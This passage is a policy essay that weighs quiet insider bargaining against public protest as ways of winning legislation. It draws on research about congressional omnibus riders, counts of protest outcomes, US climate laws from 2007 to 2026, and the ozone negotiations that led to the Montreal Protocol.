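Some lawmaking is quiet by design. Congress has to fund the government each year to avoid a partial shutdown, and it often does so with an omnibus, a single package of many spending bills. Members attach unrelated bills to these packages. Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, used plagiarism-detection software, among other methods, to find 235 such additions to packages from 2007 to 2016. They also interviewed ten people who had worked on the packages, nearly all of them staff.

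According to the staff, a member presses for a bill, often for months, and the committee responsible for the subject checks it, usually in private. Then the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the subject in each chamber must all agree, an arrangement known as the "Four Corners". One committee aide said that each of the four first names a big item that the other three may dislike, and that they then trade smaller ones. Some of these are very minor. A few senators had begun blocking minor bills on public land, and one such bill dealt with Louisiana homeowners who lacked clear title because of a nineteenth-century surveying error.

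These additions were slightly less bipartisan than public laws overall. Reynolds and Hanson scored each bill from 0, when all its cosponsors came from one party, to 1, when they split evenly. The additions averaged 0.32 and all public laws 0.38. A bill with 100 cosponsors would score 0.32 if 16 came from one party and 84 from the other, and 0.38 if the split were 19 to 81. The gap is small, but it suggests that private bargaining gets some bills passed that one party likes much more than the other, not only bills that nobody opposes.

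Privacy may not be the reason these additions pass. Members of both parties vote for an omnibus because they fear a shutdown, so the additions benefit from a deadline that most causes don't have. Reynolds and Hanson also had no list of the bills that members tried and failed to attach, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Attention from legislators and lobbyists, rather than voters, also helped. One Senate leadership aide said that an issue gets in when leaders "can't walk into a room anywhere without someone asking about" it.

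### Do easy bills simply stay obscure?

Brown Political Review objects to the Secret Congress theory on the grounds that some bills may be obscure only because they offend nobody. Its examples include the drinking-water bill and the No Surprises Act, which banned surprise medical bills. If these would have passed even with more coverage, advocates gain nothing by keeping quiet, and a bill on poverty or climate change would fail even if its sponsors avoided publicity.

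Research on journalism gives this objection some support. Curry, Lee and Oldham (2025), in *On the Congress Beat*, found that reporters preferred stories of conflict even when covering Congress's response to COVID-19, which was almost entirely bipartisan. If reporters look for conflict, divisive bills become famous because they are divisive, and famous bills would fail more often even if the publicity did them no harm.

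News coverage probably does some harm as well. Mary Layton Atkinson, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, finds that coverage dwells on partisan fights and procedure, which convinces voters that Congress is full of extremists and makes them less willing to support policy change. John Lovett, also interviewed there, finds that coverage draws in ordinary members, whose interventions bring more coverage and make it harder for leaders to pass a bill.

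The 2021 infrastructure law is still hard to reconcile with the theory. When Bazelon and Yglesias wrote in June of that year, they used the talks over Biden's infrastructure plan as their example of noisy politics. In August, 19 Republican senators voted for the bill, although the president had championed it. A defender of the theory can fairly point out that a small group of senators from both parties settled the terms in private, but this means that lawmakers can bargain quietly even over a well-publicized subject.

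On December 2, 2026, the Senate took up an even more famous subject and passed a second bill to force the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. Political Wire's *Second Epstein Transparency Bill Passes Congress* (2026) notes that no senator objected, while survivors of his abuse watched from the gallery. Publicity made a no vote politically risky for members of both parties.

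Brown Political Review's other counterexample, a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, looks less convincing now. The idea had supporters in both parties and heavy press coverage, but *The Capitol Hill Reader 158* (The Capitol Hill Reader, 2026) still listed a bill on the subject, the Stop Insider Trading Act, among the measures before the Senate in the autumn of 2026. Publicity didn't divide the parties over the ban, but it didn't quickly produce a law either. The ban may be a poor test anyway, because it would restrict the people voting on it.

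### Counting campaigns

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied a sample of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945, ranging from labor unions to religious and political movements. He drew the sample from a long list instead of choosing groups he had heard of, so it includes many forgotten failures.

Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, and whether those people gained any of the benefits it sought. Of the 53 groups, 20 won both acceptance and benefits, 22 won neither, five won only acceptance, and six won only benefits. So about half of the groups (26) won benefits for the people they represented.

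Much of the success belonged to groups with limited demands, since groups that wanted to replace their opponents rarely won. Gamson also found that six of the eight groups that used violence won benefits, compared with 20 of the 38 that neither used nor suffered it. Eight groups are too few to prove much, and some of them may have fought because they were already winning. In 1980 the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data and argued that organization and tactics made little difference. He thought success depended on whether a group wanted to displace its opponents and whether a national crisis, such as a war or depression, occurred. Gamson disputed this.

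*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the most cited count of campaigns. It covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the difference mainly to nonviolent campaigns attracting more participants. They argued that more people are able and willing to join a strike or a march than an armed group, and that a large, varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and friends of the soldiers and officials the government relies on.

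The success rate has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that nonviolent revolutions had succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time since 2010. The rate for violent ones also fell, to 8 percent. Chenoweth's explanations include smaller crowds, too much reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes and other mass noncooperation, and governments that have learned to divide and outlast movements.

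The 53 percent figure, which activists in democracies often quote, is of little use for judging their own chances. Most of the campaigns were against governments that their opponents couldn't vote out. A group that wants a safety rule or a carbon tax can vote, sue and lobby, and it needs a majority in a legislature rather than the collapse of a regime. The dataset also leaves out campaigns that never drew a thousand participants, which would include most small protest groups.

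A larger gap is that neither count includes quiet cooperation. Gamson defined a challenging group as one trying to mobilize people who were not yet mobilized, which excludes an official who seeks change through internal memos. Chenoweth and Stephan compared nonviolent campaigns with violent ones. In some of these countries, negotiators inside the regime might have ended it sooner, or they may have tried and failed, but the data don't cover such efforts.

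Local campaigns against particular projects are closer to ordinary politics. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of several hundred conflicts over fossil fuel projects worldwide. Of the projects that faced opposition, 28 percent of coal projects were canceled or delayed, 26 percent of fracking projects were canceled, and 39 percent of pipelines were stopped, suspended or lost key investors. These rates are respectable, but companies also abandon unopposed projects, for example when prices fall. Without the rate for unopposed projects, nobody can say how many of the cancellations the campaigners caused. The coal figure also includes delays, which are much smaller wins than cancellations.

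### What officials and scholars say

Social Change Lab, a London research group, interviewed British policymakers about whether protest affects decisions. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* reports that they believed most protests had little impact, but credited Extinction Rebellion, a disruptive climate group, with influencing the legal commitment to reach net zero emissions by 2050. They also credited protests against live animal exports with influencing the ban on those exports. Experts on social movements told the lab that a large protest gives politicians a credible signal of what the public wants.

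The timing makes the net zero example less clear. Ministers asked their official climate advisers about a tougher target in mid-October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The advisers recommended net zero in May 2019, shortly after the group had occupied parts of central London, and Parliament made it law in June. An official who remembers the occupation vividly might credit it with a decision that was already in progress. The protests may still have made the recommendation easier to accept, but interviews alone can't show whether they did.

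James Ozden, the founder of Social Change Lab, which asked the questions, had been involved with Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative group's directory of advocacy organizations. The lab also chose to study unusually influential movements. However, it published findings that don't help persuade donors to fund protest. It reported the officials' view that most protests achieve little, and its *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* calls the evidence of effects on policy mixed and highly dependent on context.

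Interviews are more convincing alongside a written record. Oxford Population Health describes a study of how British politicians responded to climate protest that used parliamentary debates from 2017 to 2022 as well as interviews with politicians and civil servants. Researchers can then check a minister's claim to have ignored the protesters against what the minister said in the House of Commons at the time.

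The lab also surveyed 120 academics, who rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, according to Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023). Sixty-nine percent thought disruptive tactics were effective for well-known, popular issues such as climate change, compared with 30 percent for well-known but unpopular issues such as opposition to vaccination.

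Those answers deserve less weight than the number of experts suggests. Social Change Lab chose many of the academics for *An expert survey on social movements and protest* because of their contributions to the study of movements and protest, and people seldom spend a career studying something they think is useless. Its questions also covered what makes movements succeed, not whether a movement was the best way to get the result.

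Some of the written comments are more informative than the percentages. Kevin Gillan of the University of Manchester suggested that in technical policy areas, expertise and perhaps business support could matter more than public opinion, which is close to what advocates of quiet work believe. Winnifred Louis of the University of Queensland thought the answer depended enormously on whether the government was already sympathetic. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia deliberately gave every item in one question the same rating because he thinks any of them can matter in the right setting.

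### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare pairs of proposals similar in subject, ambition, public support and support from each party, with advocates pursuing one quietly and the other in public. American state legislatures might supply such pairs, since many states consider nearly the same bill within a few years of each other. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because a group that goes public after its private talks have failed starts with a harder case. Researchers would therefore have to record what each group had tried before.

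Researchers also need a better measure of quiet effort than the number of lobbying organizations. Lobbyists in Washington file quarterly reports on the issues they work on, and British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outsiders, but neither source records phone calls or old friendships. The text matching that Reynolds and Hanson used could help by showing how much of an adviser's draft ended up in a law.

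Failures are the hardest cases to record. For public campaigns, a researcher can sample from a long list, as Gamson did. Quiet advocates would have to write down their aims before they knew the result, much as medical researchers register a trial before it starts. A university could keep the entries sealed for five or ten years so that nobody's access suffered. Few advocates would have much reason to join, and those with poor records would have the least.

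Many efforts would still be hard to classify as either quiet cooperation or public activism. Animal Charity Evaluators found no research that tested what protests add to other tactics, and it illustrates the difficulty with The Humane League, an animal welfare group. The league first asks retailers politely to stop selling eggs from caged hens. If a retailer refuses, the league threatens it with protests by an alliance of more than 100 organizations, and in the best case the retailer gives in before any protest takes place. A researcher counting protests would miss that win, and one counting private agreements would credit it to quiet cooperation.

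## United States climate policy, 2007 to 2026

American climate advocates have tried both quiet cooperation and public activism within twenty years. From 2007 to 2010, environmental groups and companies bargained over a national limit on emissions but failed to secure one. In 2020 a few senators attached smaller measures to a spending package, and in 2022 Democrats passed a very large climate law on their own. Republicans cut much of that law in 2025, so the case shows which gains lasted as well as which Congress passed.

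### A bargain between companies and environmentalists

In January 2007, more than two dozen chief executives and the leaders of several large environmental organizations announced the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to seek a cap-and-trade law. Under such a law, the government would limit total greenhouse gas emissions and lower the limit over the years, and companies would need a permit for each ton they emitted. Companies could sell spare permits, so those able to cut emissions cheaply would have a reason to cut more than their share.

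In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol reconstructed USCAP's campaign for cap and trade from interviews, press coverage and a journalist's account of the talks. USCAP's members were trying to repeat the success of a 1990 effort in which the Environmental Defense Fund worked with an electricity executive and a Republican White House on permit trading for the pollution that causes acid rain. Emissions fell much further than forecast, and at a lower cost. In 2008 both presidential candidates supported some form of cap and trade.

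Each USCAP member paid $100,000 a year and committed its chief executive to the talks, which covered details such as how many free permits each industry would get. The group published its blueprint in January 2009. In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill, 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against.

Passing the bill was harder in the Senate, where opponents can block a bill with a filibuster unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Some Democrats from states that depend on coal or oil would never support the bill, so it needed Republican votes. That summer Tea Party protesters confronted House members who had voted for it, and opponents' advertisements claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. Senator John McCain, who had sponsored earlier cap-and-trade bills, backed away while facing a primary challenger from the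 right. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill, which no Republican senator supported.

The campaign was only partly quiet. Negotiators settled the terms in private, but the new president had listed climate legislation among his top priorities, and the fight was on television for months. Bazelon and Yglesias's theory predicts that a bill this famous will fail if it also needs the other party's votes.

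### Did it lack organized support?

Skocpol thought USCAP had focused on an agreement among insiders when it needed organized supporters in states and congressional districts. Its members acted as if the United States were a parliamentary democracy, where a government can often push a bargain between business and advocacy groups through the legislature. But members of Congress answer to their own voters, and on this issue the organized pressure at home came from fossil fuel companies and the Tea Party.

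She also thought the bargain was lopsided. A company could win favorable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no second option, so they kept making concessions.

Supporters spent heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year, and another group spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. But the advertisements contained vague messages about jobs and security, and only 24 percent of Americans polled in May 2009 said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

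Skocpol compared this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations, had a $47 million budget. It began organizing early in 2008 and built a network across dozens of states. Its main demand was a government-run insurance plan that would compete with private ones. When the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in January 2010 and the bill nearly failed, HCAN dropped that demand, and its local groups kept pressing Democrats to vote yes.

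By the spring of 2010, several of the more radical climate groups had come to oppose the Senate's draft climate bills, partly because negotiators were willing to remove the Environmental Protection Agency's existing power to regulate greenhouse gases.

Comparing two campaigns can't establish that Health Care for America Now (HCAN) made the difference. The Senate had already passed a health bill, with the votes of 58 Democrats and two independents, before Scott Brown won his Senate seat, and it never voted on the climate bill. Unlike health reform, the climate bill could not pass on one party's votes. People who had worked on the health law in Washington told Skocpol that HCAN hadn't mattered much, although she thinks they underrated it. Teles and Schmitt, who compared the same two campaigns, suspected that luck explained the different outcomes.

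### The critics' replies

Skocpol had relied on a book by the journalist Eric Pooley, who later joined the Environmental Defense Fund. Pooley replied in Grist, an environmental news site, that USCAP was the most effective part of the campaign and the biggest reason the bill passed the House. He argued that it showed Congress that businesses were divided, and that its members never intended it to be the whole strategy. They also courted unions, religious groups and veterans, but none of these alliances became as strong. Pooley had watched organizers work in the states with limited success, and he doubted that anyone could have built a mass movement before the political opportunity passed.

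He also blamed the recession, Obama's decision to put health reform first, and the oil companies, which joined the fight in earnest after the House vote. Skocpol had already considered the first two. The recession didn't stop the House from passing the climate bill or Congress from passing health reform. The White House helped round up votes for Waxman–Markey months before it did the same for the health bill, and presidential persuasion was unlikely to win over Republicans who feared their own primary voters.

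Other supporters insisted that the Senate had 51 votes for the bill and that Obama could have used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Skocpol answered in Grist that in April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats had voted to rule this out for climate legislation.

That vote is a problem for both sides. If so many Democrats wanted to keep the 60-vote barrier, more skillful private bargaining would probably not have saved the bill. But Skocpol's remedy would have had to win over senators from coal and oil states, and nobody has shown that a network like HCAN could have done that. She and Pooley agreed that a future bill would need both inside bargaining and outside pressure. They disagreed about whether the lack of outside pressure was a strategic mistake or whether campaigners had tried to build it and failed.

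### Quiet climate policy

In a 2019 essay that Breakthrough Journal quotes at length, Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute criticized both carbon pricing and the Green New Deal, a plan for huge public spending on clean energy and jobs. He argued that both wrongly assumed the public cared enough about climate change to sustain a costly, partisan program covering the whole economy. He favored quiet policies that would divide the costs into smaller pieces and avoid the fight, such as having the Defense Department buy the first small nuclear reactors. He also suggested a national standard that would gradually move every electric utility to zero-carbon power, a major measure that Congress has never passed.

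Yglesias supported the view that voters won't pay much, noting in Slow Boring that Washington State voters had heavily rejected two carbon taxes, one that would have returned the revenue to taxpayers and one that would have spent it on progressive causes.

In 2024, Alex Trembath accused "climate hawks", the advocates who put climate at the center of politics, of turning bipartisan energy policy into a partisan environmental cause. Activists may have made the partisan division worse later, but they did not start it. Skocpol cites Pew surveys in which the gap between the parties widened more on the environment than on any other issue from 1987 to 2012. For much of that period, the biggest environmental groups were courting business and moderate Republicans, and the Green New Deal campaign was still years away.

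### The test of December 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed several climate measures inside a 5,593-page spending package, and President Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, signed it. The most important measure, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, requires an 85 percent cut by 2036 in the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Some HFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

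Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* (2020) describes the bargaining over HFCs. The sponsors were Tom Carper, the Democrat behind the highway bill, and John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Environmental groups brought in Democrats and industry brought in Republicans, but the sponsors also needed John Barrasso of Wyoming, who chaired the committee. In September he agreed to a deal that limited new state rules for certain uses of HFCs and let bear spray makers in his state keep using the gases.

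Companies such as Honeywell and Chemours had a great deal to gain because they make the replacement gases. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, complained that the law would enrich two corporations at consumers' expense. The bargain suited well-organized firms, as one would expect from Culpepper's work on quiet politics, and in this case it also reduced emissions.

The bargain depended on pressure as well as goodwill. Several states had passed their own HFC laws, and the prospect of more gave manufacturers, who wanted a single national rule, a reason to settle.

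NRDC's *HFC Phasedown Marks Top Climate Win of 116th Congress* (2020) cites an estimate that the law would cut emissions by the equivalent of about 900 million tons of carbon dioxide over 15 years. That is about 60 million tons a year, or roughly 4 percent of what American power plants emitted in 2019. The reductions grow as the limits tighten, and the White House's *Biden Administration Combats Super-Pollutants and Bolsters Domestic Manufacturing* (2021) estimates that they will exceed 4.5 billion tons by 2050.

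The package also authorized $35 billion for energy research and demonstration projects, though Congress still had to provide the money. It extended the tax credit for wind power by one year and the credits for solar power and carbon capture by two. The Breakthrough Institute called the package "a potent signal of the virtue of quiet climate policy".

The package shows that the method can work, but conditions for the HFC law were unusually good, with cheap substitutes, American firms ready to sell them, and a spending bill that Congress had to pass.

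### The strikes and the Inflation Reduction Act

Meanwhile, campaigners pushed for much larger measures. School strikes drew huge crowds in 2019, and the Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists, pressed Democratic presidential candidates to support a Green New Deal. Joe Biden ran in 2020 on a $2 trillion climate plan.

In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes. Democrats used reconciliation, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. The act included an estimated $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years, mostly as tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make clean-energy equipment. It did not put a general price on carbon.

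Private bargaining was essential at the end. Senate leader Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, negotiated the final terms alone and surprised most of Washington when they announced a deal in July. The deal's design also owed something to earlier laws. Leah Stokes, a political scientist interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *When and Where Can Climate Policy Succeed?* (2019), found that energy tax credits had proved popular after passing with little notice.

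The campaigners' contribution is harder to judge. Gethin and Pons studied fourteen protest waves, including the 2019 climate strikes, and found little lasting effect on public opinion. But the strikes could have influenced candidates, donors and party staff without changing public opinion. In 2009, 44 House Democrats voted against a climate bill, and none voted against the one in 2022.

A movement could help explain that new unity, but so could cheaper technology. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the cost of solar power fell by half between 2010 and 2015 and by half again by 2020, and people increasingly saw climate action as an investment boom. Subsidies are also much easier to vote for than a price on carbon.

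The Democratic-majority House passed a climate bill in 2009 without a mass movement behind it, so Democrats might well have passed a climate law in 2022 without one. Campaigners have a stronger claim to credit for the law's size, because they helped make climate one of the few issues for which the party would use its single chance to pass a bill by simple majority. Nobody has measured this effect, so it remains a plausible guess.

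### What survived

On July 4, 2025, Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Republicans had passed without Democratic votes. The table, based mostly on the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, shows what happened to the main measures.

| Measure | How it passed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| HFC phasedown | 2020, both parties | Law still in force; EPA relaxed limits on some equipment in 2026 |
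| Carbon capture credit | Extended in 2020 by both parties, raised in 2022 by Democrats | Kept, and now as generous for pumping oil as for permanent storage |
| Wind and solar credits | Extended in 2020 by both parties, enlarged in 2022 by Democrats | Phased out over about two years |
| Credits for new nuclear and advanced geothermal power | 2022, Democrats | Largely kept, with limits on foreign ties |
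| Electric car credits | 2022, Democrats | Ended September 30, 2025 |
| Clean hydrogen credit | 2022, Democrats | Deadline to start building moved up by five years |

The bipartisan measures did better overall, but a measure's original vote was a poor predictor of whether it survived. Wind and solar credits lost most of their value despite decades of support from both parties, while the nuclear credits lasted even though they came from a party-line law.

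Noah Kaufman, who wrote the Center's analysis of wind and solar, points to cost and purpose. Subsidies for young technologies are cheap, and members of both parties like innovation. Wind and solar credits cost far more, and the Biden administration had made them central to its climate strategy. A defender of quiet policy could argue that this prominence led to their repeal. But Republicans were also looking for money, and repealing an expensive subsidy saves a lot of it, while repealing the HFC law would save almost nothing.

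According to C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), the House first passed a version of the bill that essentially repealed the clean electricity credits, but Republicans later chose to spare several technologies.

In May 2026, EPA relaxed the AIM Act rules for new refrigeration equipment, which limit a refrigerant's warming effect compared with that of carbon dioxide. For new supermarket systems, it raised the limit from 150 or 300 to 1,400 until 2032. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) called the act "inherently inflationary", but the agency kept the act's 85 percent cut in HFC supply. EPA could relax the equipment rules because Congress had written only that the agency "may" restrict particular uses. The supply cut is mandatory and has so far remained in place under a hostile administration.

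Resnick reports in *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff* that EPA expects the delays to add 68.1 million tons of emissions through 2050. That is about 1.5 percent of the savings the White House had forecast.

Many of the objections came from business. Contracting Business' *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline* reports that equipment manufacturers and distributors opposed the looser refrigeration limits. The manufacturers had redesigned products and rebuilt production lines to meet the original deadlines. Supermarket chains, which wanted the delay, prevailed. In July NRDC filed a *Petition for Review* (2026) against the rule in a federal appeals court.

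Lobbying by clean energy companies may have protected parts of the 2022 climate law. In Legal Planet's *Quiet Climate Policy*, legal scholar Eric Biber argued that paying for large amounts of clean energy creates companies that will lobby to keep the support. Renewable energy firms lost badly in 2025, but he thinks they would have lost more if the industry had been smaller. Biber was replying to Yglesias, who wanted to spend less on adopting existing technology and more on unsolved technical problems. Biber agrees that successful climate policy will often be quiet, but he objects to keeping it small because research grants create few defenders.

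### Too small to matter?

Even supporters of the 2020 package admitted its limits. Schumer called its provisions a significant step but said they were not enough to meet the demands of the science. MIT Technology Review's *Why Democrats shouldn't reject the GOP's climate innovation agenda* (2020) advised Democrats to support small Republican bills, while repeatedly saying that these would achieve a tiny fraction of what was necessary. Yglesias wrote that quiet policy would "almost certainly not" hold warming to two degrees. He defended it on the grounds that louder politics wouldn't do so either, and that every bit of avoided warming helps.

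Survival rates favor small measures and can mislead because they ignore the size of each measure's effect. A law that promises to cut emissions by 100 units and loses 80 percent of its effect still achieves twice as much as one that cuts 10 units and keeps all of its effect. The 2022 law may be an example, since companies had already built factories and power plants before it was cut back, and several credits remain. A full comparison would also count the harm from any backlash and the investments that companies abandoned when the rules changed.

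People who credit public pressure point out that no private negotiation has produced climate spending on the scale of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. But the law also required Democratic control of both chambers of Congress, which ended within months when Republicans won the House. When Republicans next controlled both chambers and the presidency, in 2025, they undid much of the law through budget reconciliation, the same procedure Democrats had used to pass it.

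### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has since moved to how much Democrats should talk about climate change. In September 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, advised them not to say "climate change". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who according to Grist (2026) has given more than 300 speeches on the subject, coined the term "climate hushers" for people who give such advice. He told Fortune (2026) that silence was a strategic "blunder", because climate change now raises the cost of home insurance and lowers property values. Covering Climate Now's *Getting Real About “Climate Hushers”* objects that the hushers are realistic about politics but ignore the science.

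Grist reports an analysis that bears on whether climate policy lost Democrats the 2024 election. Counties that received federal investments in infrastructure and manufacturing swung very slightly toward Harris, though voters mostly didn't know the government was behind the projects. In *Climate policy denial*, advaitcore points out that observers have drawn opposite conclusions about Biden's program. One critic, Propp, thinks it was too visible and so made an easy target. The geographer Matt Huber thinks voters hardly noticed it, and wants Democrats to campaign on the cost of energy.

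In *The Climate Hushing Is Coming from Inside the House* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026), Trembath denies that pundits caused the silence on climate. He writes that inflation, higher interest rates, the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and the rise of artificial intelligence have made climate a lower priority, even among progressive politicians and activist groups. If he is right, the present silence is a weak test of quiet policy, because politicians who stop mentioning climate when voters have other worries aren't necessarily negotiating in private.

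Some House Democrats plan to use both methods in turn. According to SEEC's *Dems temper post-midterm climate expectations*, members of the House coalition are looking for energy and environmental measures that could win Republican votes in the next few years. They are also preparing for a larger climate law in 2029, the earliest a Democrat could be back in the White House.

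## Ozone, smallpox and nuclear testing

The HFC law that Congress passed in 2020 follows the timetable of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement under which governments ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. People who favor quiet cooperation often cite the protocol and the eradication of smallpox. The nuclear agreements of the Cold War are more disputed examples, because scientists and diplomats worked on them in private while crowds demanded them in the streets.

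### Spray cans

From the 1930s, companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam, solvents and spray cans because these gases are cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability made CFCs dangerous. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation releases their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can then destroy many ozone molecules, and the ozone layer protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

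Molina and Rowland took their result straight to the public. At a press conference arranged with the environmental group NRDC, they called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Manufacturers responded with full-page advertisements, and a trade magazine suggested that the chemists were Soviet agents.

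The boycott succeeded quickly. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs. A federal ban began on October 15, 1978, according to EPA's *Ozone Depletion*, but by then almost every American company had switched, helped by the lower cost of other propellants. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

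Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace the boycott's effect on DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The boycott put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. It left American factories able to make far more CFCs than they could sell, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. The campaign over hairspray and deodorant had turned one of DuPont's most successful products into a poor business, which made CFCs much easier for the company to give up later.

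### The quiet years

Political scientist Roger Pielke doubts that the public mattered much. He points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems in a poll from the winter of 1987–88. The New York Times ran about 20 stories about it in 1982, but ten leading newspapers together printed fewer than that in every other year from 1977 to 1985. He suggests that governments may have acted partly because so few people were paying attention.

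But those years begin after the fight over spray cans and end just before the important negotiations. Governments also adopted very little regulation during them. In March 1985, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research and adopt unspecified policies. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect the ozone layer. If a lack of attention were enough, governments should have agreed on limits in those years.

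Insiders did useful work in this period. About 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year on a joint assessment of the ozone layer, which later gave negotiators a common set of facts. Pielke credits Radford Byerly, a congressional staff member, with most of the wording of a 1977 law that required EPA to regulate any substance it could "reasonably" expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger health, without waiting for proof.

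EPA declared in 1980 that CFCs still posed a danger, but the Reagan administration did nothing. In 1984, NRDC's lawyer sued, as he recalls in NRDC's *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*. The settlement became a court order that required EPA to propose a decision on CFCs by May 1987 and make a final one by November. This was a "penalty default" of the kind Mansbridge and Martin's task force recommended, since the United States might have to restrict its own companies if diplomats failed to reach a treaty. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* calls the settlement important leverage at home and abroad. NRDC has an interest in saying so, but the government's own papers support the claim.

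### Reagan's decision

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by about 40 percent every spring. Nobody had predicted this, and most scientists were not yet sure that CFCs were responsible. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless call the "ozone hole" a political trigger, because the image drew more public attention than a gradual decline could have.

Seventy-nine European and American environmental groups called for an end to CFCs within ten years, schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging, and Wirth (1986) presented a joint statement from environmental groups at the opening round of treaty talks. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that environmental groups in the 1980s generally avoided apocalyptic language. But an NRDC lawyer warned in 1986 of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl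 look like a trash fire at the county dump."

That September, a trade association of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs dropped its opposition to international limits, and DuPont followed. The remaining opponents were in Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and Reagan's cabinet.

The cabinet disagreed over whether to seek a 20 percent cut in CFCs or to add a further 30 percent later. According to a letter from Secretary of State George Shultz, industry could make the 20 percent cut with existing products, while the further cut would require new substitutes. The larger target would therefore give companies a reason to invent them.

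National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) publishes the analysis that swayed some of the doubters. Reagan's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits exceeding costs by about 100 to 1. The further cut would save another 78,700 lives. On June 24, Reagan initialed every option that the State Department and EPA supported. The White House chose not to publicize the decision.

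The ozone treaty was in part a triumph of quiet work, but one of the insiders' main arguments was that outsiders would otherwise impose something worse. Benedick's briefing paper, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), listed the court case, bills in Congress that would cut American CFCs by up to 95 percent, and a Senate vote of 80 to 2 for a strong treaty. He warned of a "domestic political backlash" if the administration retreated. Opponents inside the administration had also been ridiculed for suggesting that people could deal with the problem by wearing hats and sunglasses, and Benedick thought this ridicule eventually led to Reagan's decision. The archive gives more weight to Shultz and the economists. Nobody knows exactly what changed Reagan's mind between June 18, when he wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers, and June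 24.

### Why an agreement was possible

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the century. Maxwell and Briscoe stress that it directly affected few companies. Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the business, and the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90 percent of world production and consumption.

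Substitutes also existed, at least in the laboratory. DuPont had identified several in the 1970s but stopped work on them because nobody would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal. A treaty would create a market for them. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price of CFCs, with higher profits and fewer competitors.

Buyers hardly noticed the price difference when substitutes replaced CFCs. CFCs cost less than $2 a kilogram, and a household refrigerator needed perhaps 300 grams of coolant, or about 50 cents' worth. Even at ten times the price, a substitute would add less than $5 to the refrigerator's cost.

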